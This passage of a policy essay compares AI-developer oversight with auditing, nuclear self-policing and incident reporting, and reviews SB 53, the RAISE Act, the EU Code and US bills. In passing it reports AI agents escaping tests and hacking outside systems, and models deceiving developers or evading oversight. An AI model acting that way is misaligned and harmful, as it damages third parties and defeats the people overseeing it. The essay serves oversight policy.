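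| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; needs research and trials |

By this measure, the August inquiry at OpenAI was probably closer to level 1, because the evaluators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR's access at Anthropic since October looks closer to level 2.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their independence by disclosing financial relationships and waiting before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. A nonprofit body would set standards, with government approval, and could take away an auditor's accreditation. It would resemble the American board that has supervised companies' financial auditors since 2002. Auditors could publish redacted reports and give full versions to the company's board and, in some cases,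 to regulators. This would answer most of McCandlish's concern.

Gujarat already had technical standards, time limits, certificates that the regulator could revoke and severe penalties, yet 29 per cent of audits falsely reported compliance. Accreditation and disclosure rules may therefore achieve little if the company keeps choosing and paying its auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but it leaves the choice of method open. An overseer should treat that choice as the most important part of the plan. Several people who wrote the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could do these audits. They therefore have an interest in creating demand for audits, though less obviously in losing control over which clients they take.

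### Too few evaluators for random assignment

The obvious way to apply the Gujarat result is to assign evaluators to developers at random. An important objection is that too few people are qualified. Brundage and colleagues say that expanding the auditing profession quickly without lowering its quality is one of the most urgent challenges. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

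If six developers each needed four outside assessments a year, and each assessment took one team 11 weeks, the length of METR's study of Anthropic's research, the work would take 264 team-weeks, or six teams working 44 weeks a year. Finding six good teams would be hard but possible. Specialisation is the greater difficulty, because a team that can judge biological risks may know little about hacking. If only two teams can assess biological risks and one is ineligible because it recently worked for the developer, a random draw would have only one team to pick from.

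Developers' worries about trade secrets could shrink the pool of evaluators further. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would leave each evaluator with a single developer to please. A better compromise would be to bar individual staff from other developers for a period, while letting their organisation work elsewhere.

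Random assignment is only one of the four changes that the Gujarat experiment tested, and the others need fewer evaluators. An overseer could start with these rules:

- Every developer pays into a common fund, according to its size, whatever the evaluators find.
- The overseer chooses the evaluator for each assessment from an approved list, and draws at random when at least three have the skills and no conflict of interest.
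- The fund pays a fee fixed in advance, high enough to do the work properly.
- A second body repeats a randomly chosen fifth of the tests without telling the first evaluator which ones.
- A developer that objects to an evaluator must give the overseer its reasons in writing, and cannot name a replacement.

The Gujarat study could not separate the effects of its four changes, so nobody knows how well it would work for the overseer to choose the inspectors when a random draw is impossible. This would still take the choice away from the developer. The overseer might develop favourites of its own, so it should publish its choices and the reasons for them.

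Organisations that refuse industry money on principle, as METR does, might also refuse money from a fund that developers finance. The overseer could let them work without a fee under the same rules. But donations are unlikely to pay for continuous inspection of every large developer, and a donor can stop giving for reasons unrelated to safety.

Repeating an AI test is also harder than repeating a pollution reading. Two competent evaluators can get different scores from the same model because they give it different instructions or tools. The second body should therefore start by rerunning the first evaluator's exact procedure, and ask about any large difference before accusing anyone of dishonesty. The second body also needs the same model. Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away for safety. Developers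 should have to keep a secure copy of the exact version of every model that outsiders have tested, until the overseer agrees that nobody needs to recheck the results.

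## Letting an industry inspect itself

Few qualified evaluators are available, so AI companies could inspect each other instead. American nuclear operators have done this since an accident frightened them in 1979.

### Three Mile Island and the operators' institute

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, but the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted, though little radiation got out. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the crew had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power, so its core survived. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

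The presidential commission on Three Mile Island wanted strict government standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how INPO worked and wanted a similar body for the oil industry.

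INPO had 26 member companies with 66 sites, and it inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff from other companies who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing its report. It also watched crews handle simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to just tick boxes.

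Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. Anyone whose site had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

The public did not see the grades, but the plant owners' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, did. It underwrites essentially all property insurance for American nuclear plants, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). The insurer charged well-graded sites less. Any company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none had ever left.

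INPO's members funded it in proportion to the number of reactors they owned. Its budget was $99 million in 2010, enough to match industry salaries, which government agencies can rarely do. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, questioned whether a body funded by the industry could be impartial.

### Why the operators policed each other

The political scientist Joseph Rees gave the best-known explanation in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Before Three Mile Island, each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, the companies realised that the public would judge them all by the worst operator, so one careless company could close every plant. This fear proved reasonable when Germany shut down all 17 of its own reactors after the Fukushima accident (commentary from the think tank CNAS, 2025).

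The Price-Anderson Act can require the owners of all American reactors to help pay for the damage from a major accident at any one of them. Jack Devanney, a blogger and critic of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it is why the industry set up INPO so quickly.

When an accident at one company would hurt the whole industry, companies have a reason to police each other, but not necessarily the power to do it. Suppose one of six companies can earn $2 billion by skipping a safety check. Skipping it adds 1 percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost each company $50 billion. The company's own expected cost is $500 million, so it goes ahead. The expected cost to the other five is $2.5 billion in total, but they can stop it only if they have some way to punish it.

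INPO has no legal authority over its members, and much of its power has come from the regulator, the NRC. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected again, but did not get a satisfactory response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The company now needed the NRC's permission to restart, which gave INPO's criticism much more force. An INPO panel condemned the company's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs.

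Electric utilities also policed their own storage of toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan, but there the federal environmental regulator stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. It belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also runs nuclear plants inspected by INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety body. The same organisation therefore worked under self-policing with a strong regulator for its nuclear plants and without one for its coal ash. This is only one case, however, and an ash spill was unlikely to shut down the whole industry, so the utilities' weaker shared interest in preventing accidents may explain the difference in outcomes equally well.

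### What the public loses

The NRC's inspectors may read INPO's reports but may not keep them or base regulatory action on them. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes two signs that the NRC was relying on INPO. In 1982 the NRC cut one type of team inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing something similar, a small change for an agency that carried out about 6,000 inspections a year. Over two years it also dropped about 12 public safety notices because INPO had already warned the operators privately.

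The auditors recommended publishing the notices anyway. INPO had argued that distributing its own reports more widely would make plant staff less candid and companies more defensive. That is a good reason to keep an inspector's conversations with staff private, but not for a regulator to withhold its own warning about a faulty valve.

### Whether INPO made plants safer

By 2011 the industry had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s and had cut its rate of collective radiation accidents to a sixth. In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

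These figures cannot isolate INPO's effect, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Operators had a commercial motive to avoid emergency shutdowns too, since even a simple one costs about $10 million, by an INPO executive's estimate.

The absence of another meltdown is weak evidence too. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the official estimate of the risk of serious core damage at Davis-Besse was around 1 in 20,000 a year. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979. If they all had that risk, the chance of no such accident in that time would be about 80 per cent, and at five times the risk it would still be about one in three.

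### Davis-Besse: a good rating and a negotiated date

On 7 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the six-inch-thick steel cap of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through the cap to its stainless steel lining, which was less than a third of an inch thick and bulging. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

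The corrosion had probably taken several years. During that time the NRC consistently rated the owner, FirstEnergy, a "good performer" and so inspected the plant less. The NRC's inspectors on site knew about acid deposits on the cap but did not recognise what they meant. INPO's grade for the plant is confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether INPO's inspectors did better. In the 1990s the NRC compared its own rating of Davis-Besse with an INPO evaluation and found the two "in substantial agreement".

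Two inspectors may agree because they share a mistake. NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), a set of internal working notes, records that both the industry and the NRC had failed to understand earlier cases of cracking and acid corrosion. NRC staff believed that dry boric acid was not corrosive. French operators had been replacing their reactor caps, but the NRC thought they were overreacting and never asked why. An inspector from a French plant might have been more useful at Davis-Besse than another American one.

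In 2001, after cracked tubes turned up at a plant in South Carolina, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could wait. Inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its reactor was due to refuel at the end of March 2002. In September the NRC's staff concluded that FirstEnergy's plant failed four of the agency's five safety principles, and they later drafted an order to shut it down.

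At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor 7°F cooler until then and assign an operator to start the emergency cooling. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing", and the agency later learned that the operator would have other duties.

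The NRC estimated the added risk of core damage at 1 in 18,500 a year, more than five times the level at which it would normally refuse a change to a licence, and that estimate left out corrosion. The NRC also thought it needed firm proof of a leak to order a shutdown, which nobody could get while the reactor was running. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had faced a similar demand for proof.

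The NRC's inspector general concluded that a desire to limit FirstEnergy's costs had largely driven the decision. The commissioners called his report "unjustified, unfair, and misleading", according to the NRC. The congressional auditors could not settle the dispute because the NRC had kept no record of the key meetings.

In a confidential report leaked to the New York Times, INPO later blamed the plant's managers for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem (Schaefer, 2002, *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*). The plant stayed shut for two years. The case counts against relying on peer inspection, but it does not favour a government inspector either, since the NRC had more evidence than anyone outside the company and still agreed to wait.

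### Companies that do not feel like hostages

Newer nuclear companies have less reason to fear the effects of another company's accident. Many would-be developers have only designs on paper, whereas an established operator could lose plants worth billions. In April 2026, Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join, and one said it was too early to commit.

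Meanwhile the NRC was planning fewer inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture and called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Each body may do less because it expects the other to be watching, like the guards in Sagan's account who rely on one another. The danger is greatest at a company that INPO does not inspect.

### Proposals for AI companies

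The management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj applied Rees's idea to AI in October 2026. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, he argues that the largest AI companies increasingly understand that they are "hostages of one another" and could learn from the nuclear industry how to regulate themselves. He still considers government regulation essential, so his view is closer than the headlines suggest to that of Tom Wheeler, a former head of the FCC, whose article *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* appeared in September.

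Bhardwaj also writes that if one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. AI companies compete for the same customers, whereas the nuclear companies of 1979 mostly had a monopoly in their own area, so a careless operator in Ohio took no customers from a careful one in Georgia.

Outside evaluators working inside AI companies, such as METR's team at Anthropic, have access similar to that of INPO's visiting inspectors. But they do not come from rival developers, give comparable grades or report to a room of rival chief executives. INPO's inspectors also learned by visiting many plants. Evaluators will lose much of that advantage if companies stop them from working at more than one developer at a time, as some have discussed.

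The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes a different plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, and developers could choose to have one of them certify that they met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly.

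Ball's legal protection would attract companies that care little about the industry's reputation, the kind INPO is struggling with. But competition among certifiers would let developers choose the most lenient one, much as polluting plants in Gujarat could choose their own auditors. American nuclear operators had only one institute to join. Random rechecks like those in Gujarat would reduce this risk. The protection covers misuse by customers, so a developer would presumably remain liable if its own agent broke into another company's systems during a test.

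### Which of the nuclear conditions AI companies meet

James Ellis, a former president of INPO, attributes its success to the involvement of chief executives, an exclusive focus on safety, industry support, accountability and independence. INPO is only partly independent, since its board consists mainly of its members' chief executives. The table adds conditions that the cases above suggest.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | AI companies |
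|---|---|---|
| One company's accident could stop them all | Yes | Partly; in summer 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models separately |
| Members do not compete for customers | Mostly, in 1979 | No |
| Every company belongs | Yes, until the recent startups | No; six signed the White House accord |
| A regulator can shut a member down | Yes | Partly; the EU can order recalls, and the US has used export controls |
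| Poor results cost money | Yes, through insurance | No common insurer |
| Members share measures of safety | Yes, such as emergency shutdowns | No |
| Chief executives see each other's grades | Yes | No |
| Inspectors know the technology | Yes, with staff on loan from other members | Partly; there are few evaluators, and rivals do not lend staff |
| The body works only on safety | Yes | Unclear; the accord's board has yet to meet |

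AI companies don't fully meet any of these conditions. Some would be fairly easy to create. Developers could insure themselves jointly, or the law could make them share the cost of a major accident, and either would give them a financial reason to watch each other. Competition is much harder to remove. The oil-spill commission expected secrecy between competitors to be an obstacle in the oil industry too, because oil companies guard their technology more closely than nuclear operators do.

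The part of INPO's work most worth copying is telling every member about problems at one plant, without naming the plant. This needs few of these conditions. Such a warning about Davis-Besse might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. An AI institute could do the same with failures in tests. Ball notes that companies might break competition law by sharing this information directly, so they would need a third party to collect it.

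An overseer should be able to read everything the institute sends to its members and use it to decide where to inspect. The overseer should also keep doing its own inspections, however good the institute becomes, and publish its own warnings even when the companies have already heard them.

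## Setting deadlines for telling victims, authorities and the public

A legal deadline would probably not have brought the warning about Davis-Besse's stuck valve to Three Mile Island in time. Most notice laws limit only the time between a company accepting that something has gone wrong and telling the authorities. Before that, someone has to recognize the problem and escalate it, and either step can take much longer.

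### Recognition: the General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling small cars because a heavy key ring or a knock from a knee could move the ignition switch out of the "run" position while someone was driving. The engine then stalled, steering and braking became harder, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. The recall grew to about 2.6 million cars, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

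GM's engineers had known since about 2004 that the ignition switch could slip. The board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took a decade. His 2014 report found that different departments knew different parts of the explanation. The engineers who handled complaints classed the stalls as a matter of customer convenience, because a driver could still steer to the roadside. They did not realise that turning the switch also turned off the airbags, although GM had designed the cars that way. Other staff had files on crashes in which the airbags had failed, but did not know the cause. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper connected the two facts in a report on a crash that killed two teenagers, but nobody at GM acted on the company's copy.

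In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without giving it a new part number, so when colleagues noticed that the failures stopped in later models, they could find no change to explain it. By 2013 an expert working for a dead driver's family had compared the old and new switches and found the difference.

Valukas found no evidence that anyone had knowingly traded safety for money. GM chose and paid him, and his law firm had worked for the company before, so this finding deserves more caution than his timeline of events.

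American law gives a carmaker five working days to tell the regulator once it has determined that a car has a safety defect. GM paid a $35 million penalty for reporting late, but the rule had not shortened the years before GM made that determination. A deadline that starts with the company's own determination can even lengthen the delay, because the company can postpone reporting by putting off the decision.

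An AI developer can scatter its knowledge in the same way. Suppose 30 suspicious network connections occur in a month and three teams see ten each. If each team investigates only after 15, nobody investigates, although one team reading all 30 would have started after the fifteenth. A single log read by a named person would prevent this. Developers also need to hear from outsiders, who may spot the link between events first, as the trooper did. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree to check police reports, news and social media for signs of serious incidents, and to tell users and other companies how to report them. These promises are in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the Code's rules for the most advanced models.

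### Escalation: TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Dulles airport near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia about 25 miles from the runway, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the crew for their approach. The pilots took this to mean they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, while the controller expected them to keep to the safe minimum heights along the way. Investigators disagreed about whether the crew or the controllers were more to blame.

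About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported it through a scheme United had recently set up to let its pilots report errors without punishment, and the airline warned its other pilots. The warning did not reach TWA's pilots, and news of the danger did not reach anyone both able and willing to warn every airline.

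In 1975 the aviation regulator, the FAA, invited pilots and controllers to report mistakes and offered them some immunity. Many were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which had no power over pilots, agreed to collect the reports instead, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew sends NASA a description of what happened. Analysts look first for hazards that need an urgent alert, and may telephone the reporter for details. They then remove the names, return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, stamped with the date, and add the anonymous account to a public database. If the FAA later opens a case over the same event, the reporter can produce the stamped slip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the reporter meets these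 conditions:

- The reporter filed within ten days.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the reporter was unfit to fly.
- The FAA had found no other violation by the reporter in the previous five years.

NASA has received about two million reports. They are useful for finding hazards that nobody had thought to look for, but they cannot show how common a hazard is. If reports of one mistake rose from 100 to 200 from one year to the next because pilots reported 20 per cent of such mistakes instead of 10 per cent, the mistake would have happened 1,000 times in both years.

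### Disclosure: Kyshtym and Cruise

On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium works in the Urals, near the town of Kyshtym, after its cooling failed. The fallout contaminated thousands of square miles. Soviet authorities moved about 1,000 people from the nearest villages in the first ten days or so, without telling them why, and about 10,000 over the next two years. The last villagers they moved had been eating contaminated food for months.

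The Soviet government admitted the Mayak explosion in June 1989, almost 32 years after it happened. It had announced the Chernobyl accident after about 68 hours. The wind carried little of Mayak's fallout abroad, so the government faced no pressure from foreign monitoring stations to disclose the explosion.

Other governments that were building up nuclear power helped the Soviet Union keep the accident secret. The US Central Intelligence Agency learned of it within a few years but published nothing until a freedom-of-information request in the 1970s. The agency had sources to protect, but critics suspected that the American government also wanted to protect its own nuclear industry. When the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish.

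An organization can also keep a failure secret by reporting it on time but leaving out the worst part. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company that GM mostly owned. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

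Cruise met regulators the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The company planned to play the video without describing what it showed, but poor internet connections interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the federal road-safety regulator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it first heard of the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after its meeting with Cruise. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

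Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and found no intent to deceive. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. A month later GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

The federal rule required a first report within a day, and Cruise met that deadline. A better form could have required the company to state whether the vehicle moved after the collision, and a named executive to sign the answer. For an AI test, the form should require the developer to state what the agent did after the first breach, how many outside systems it reached, and what the developer has not yet examined.

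### When to punish and when to protect

Threatening to punish silence works better when outsiders are likely to discover the event. A company that thinks only about money will report if the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the cost of reporting. Suppose an honest report would cost a developer $10 million in lost business. The penalty would have to be a little over $11 million with a 90 per cent chance of discovery, but more than $200 million with a 5 per cent chance.

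Deaths, injuries and large thefts usually leave evidence outside the company, so mandatory reporting backed by a penalty suits them. The victims also need a warning whether or not the company wants to give one, and the regulator must be free to act on what it learns. For example, California might have found it harder to suspend Cruise's permits if a law had promised that nobody would use the company's report against it.

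Often the only record of a near miss is in the company's own logs. A heavy enough penalty for hiding near misses might still force companies to report them, but it would also give companies a reason not to look for them. Some GM employees told Valukas that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. Protecting those who report makes reporting less risky. United's crew had little reason to hide a mistake that would not be held against them.

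The aviation system protects a pilot who makes an honest mistake, but it excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations, and it does not protect an airline that hides a crash. AI law should likewise protect staff and reports of harmless near misses, and penalize companies that conceal harm.

### The AI reporting laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final amendments on 27 March 2026. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice adds deadlines in days. The table draws on AGORA's copy of the Californian law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026); the Code; and, for the EU penalties,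 WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights, or from loss of control; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises that risk | Almost the same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; in the Code, also a serious cybersecurity breach |
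| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | When it becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
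| Who is told | The state's Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | The EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Whether the public learns | Only through a yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | Only through a yearly anonymised summary, from 2028 | No general duty to publish incident reports |
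| Protection for staff who report | Yes, for staff who work on these risks | None in the Act | The EU's general whistleblower law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The Code allows ten days to report a death but only five to report a cyberattack. This makes sense if the deadline exists to prevent further harm, because an intruder may still be inside other systems. The first report may have gaps, but signatories must update it at least every four weeks until they have dealt with the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

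The definition of an incident matters more than the length of the deadline. New York gives developers 72 hours to report and California gives them 15 days, a difference the New York bill's sponsor emphasized, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Suppose an agent leaves a hacking test, breaks into a hospital's computers and copies patients' records, and nobody is hurt. California defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The hospital's losses would be far smaller, so the developer would probably have to report only if the agent had also deceived it, and not if the test was designed to bring out such deception. New York's definition is nearly the same, so without reportable deception neither state's deadline would apply. Under the Code,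 the developer would have five days to report.

None of the three sets of rules obliges the developer to tell the hospital. American health-privacy law gives a hospital up to 60 days to warn patients of a breach, but the 60 days start only when the hospital discovers it. The people with the most to lose would depend on an overseer or the developer choosing to pass on the news.

### Protection for staff who report

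Valukas described a GM employee who worked on an early notice to dealers about the switch and was reluctant to press safety concerns because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so. Legal protection can speed up escalation by giving such an employee another way to raise concerns.

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues about a substantial danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

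These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who notices strange traffic might not qualify and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The chapter also does not protect an outside evaluator's staff, who may see a problem first. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible. New York's final act dropped both whistleblower protection and outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

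When the EU Code's safety chapter appeared in 2025, the experts who led its drafting warned that existing legal protections for whistleblowers were limited. They asked the AI Office for a dedicated channel that would allow anonymous contact. The Commission has since launched a whistleblower tool, which will help only if staff have time to read the reports. In summer 2026 the Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office, according to Fortune (2026).

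### Models that never reach the market

Developers often run their riskiest tests on models that they have not released. California's law covers these models because it applies to anyone who trains a sufficiently large model. Developers reporting an incident must state whether they were using the model internally. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

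European law is less clear. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act begin when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI has said the main model in that breach was an internal research model it never released. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

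The Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October 2026. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the requests as the first test of how far the rules reach. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers disagree.

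The Commission's view has some support. The Code calls for signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to plan for models they are developing or using, as well as those they sell. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites research concluding that the Act covers AI systems deployed inside a company, with only narrow exceptions. But signing the Code is voluntary, and a company could argue that the Code cannot add duties that the Act does not impose. The company could also argue that an accidental escape is not a "test in real-world conditions", because nobody planned a test.

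If the companies' lawyers won, a developer would have stricter duties for a finished product than for an experimental model with its safeguards lowered. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to report harm outside their own systems, whether or not the model is a commercial product.

For now, disclosure depends much on companies' goodwill. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their summer incidents before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a German wiki, though this caused no obvious serious harm. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, credits the filing partly to the Code's provision that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission did not say when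 it received the report or which article the report came under, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

### Proposals in California and Washington

On 18 November 2026, California's government recommended wider incident reporting, compulsory outside checks and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are recommendations, so SB 53's definitions and deadlines stay the same until the legislature acts. Eight days earlier, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) had argued that California needed to ensure the government received enough information about serious incidents.

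Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in June 2026. It would give developers seven days to report an incident, starting when they know, or reasonably believe, that it has happened. An incident would not have to cause harm to be reportable. A model's attempt to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access to a system would be enough. The hospital break-in would therefore probably count, unless the developer could show that the test was designed to elicit the behaviour and that the model would not do the same in normal use.

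The bill also covers near misses, but only those in which luck or an outsider prevented serious harm. A developer need not report an event that its own safeguard stopped. This keeps the number of reports manageable, but it leaves out cases in which only the last of several safeguards held. The Code defines a near miss more broadly, as a serious incident that could have happened but did not, but it mostly calls for signatories to consider near misses in their own risk assessments.

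The Commerce Secretary would receive the reports and could fine a developer up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules. Congressional leaders would hear within 48 hours if serious harm was imminent or continuing, and otherwise within 30 days. The public would have no right to see the reports, and the bill does not protect employees who speak up.

Its protection for companies is much broader than aviation's protection for pilots. No government could use a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting rules. Investigators could still build a case from evidence they obtained independently. This protection suits a near miss but seems too generous for an incident that harmed an outsider, because an honest report might contain the best evidence for changing the rules.

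A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and three of the four kinds of incident it covers would count even if they caused no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum. The bill would also bring the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to the office of one of its backers, cited by Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Whether that would strengthen those laws depends on the final text.

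Moran's bill and the FRONTIER Act are both before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists no amendments to Moran's bill. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects interest from both parties in the next Congress but considers the timing uncertain. Meanwhile, as De Mooy notes, the federal government has no duty to tell the public the results of its own reviews of unreleased models.

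### Deadlines for an AI test

A developer and an evaluator could agree on stricter deadlines in their contract without waiting for a law. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Step | Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 24 hours after each run, and daily during a long one | A named person checks the logs for contact with outside systems |
| Escalation | 4 hours after anyone suspects such contact | The duty manager hears; if nobody answers, the person who noticed may warn the system's owner directly |
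| Telling the victim | 24 hours after the first suspicion | The owner learns which systems the agent reached, when, and whom to call |
| Telling the overseer | The same 24 hours, then weekly | The overseer receives the same facts and a list of what remains unknown |
| Telling the public | 30 days | A public account, which the overseer may delay while a security hole remains open |
| Sharing near misses | One month | An independent body collects reports without names and warns other developers |

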